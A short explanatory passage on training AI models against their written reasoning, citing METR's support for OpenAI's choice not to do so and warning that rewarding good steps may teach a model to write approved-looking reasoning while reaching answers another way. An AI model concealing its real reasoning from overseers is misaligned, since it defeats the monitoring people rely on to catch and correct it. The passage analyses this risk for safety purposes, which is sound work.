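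METR welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their written reasoning, since such training could pressure a model to conceal its intentions. The same worry applies to rewarding good steps. A model might learn to write steps that people approve of while reaching its answers in some other way. It would then look better by a procedural standard even if its actual reasoning hadn't improved. A low trace error can't rule this out, because the annotators see only what the model wrote.
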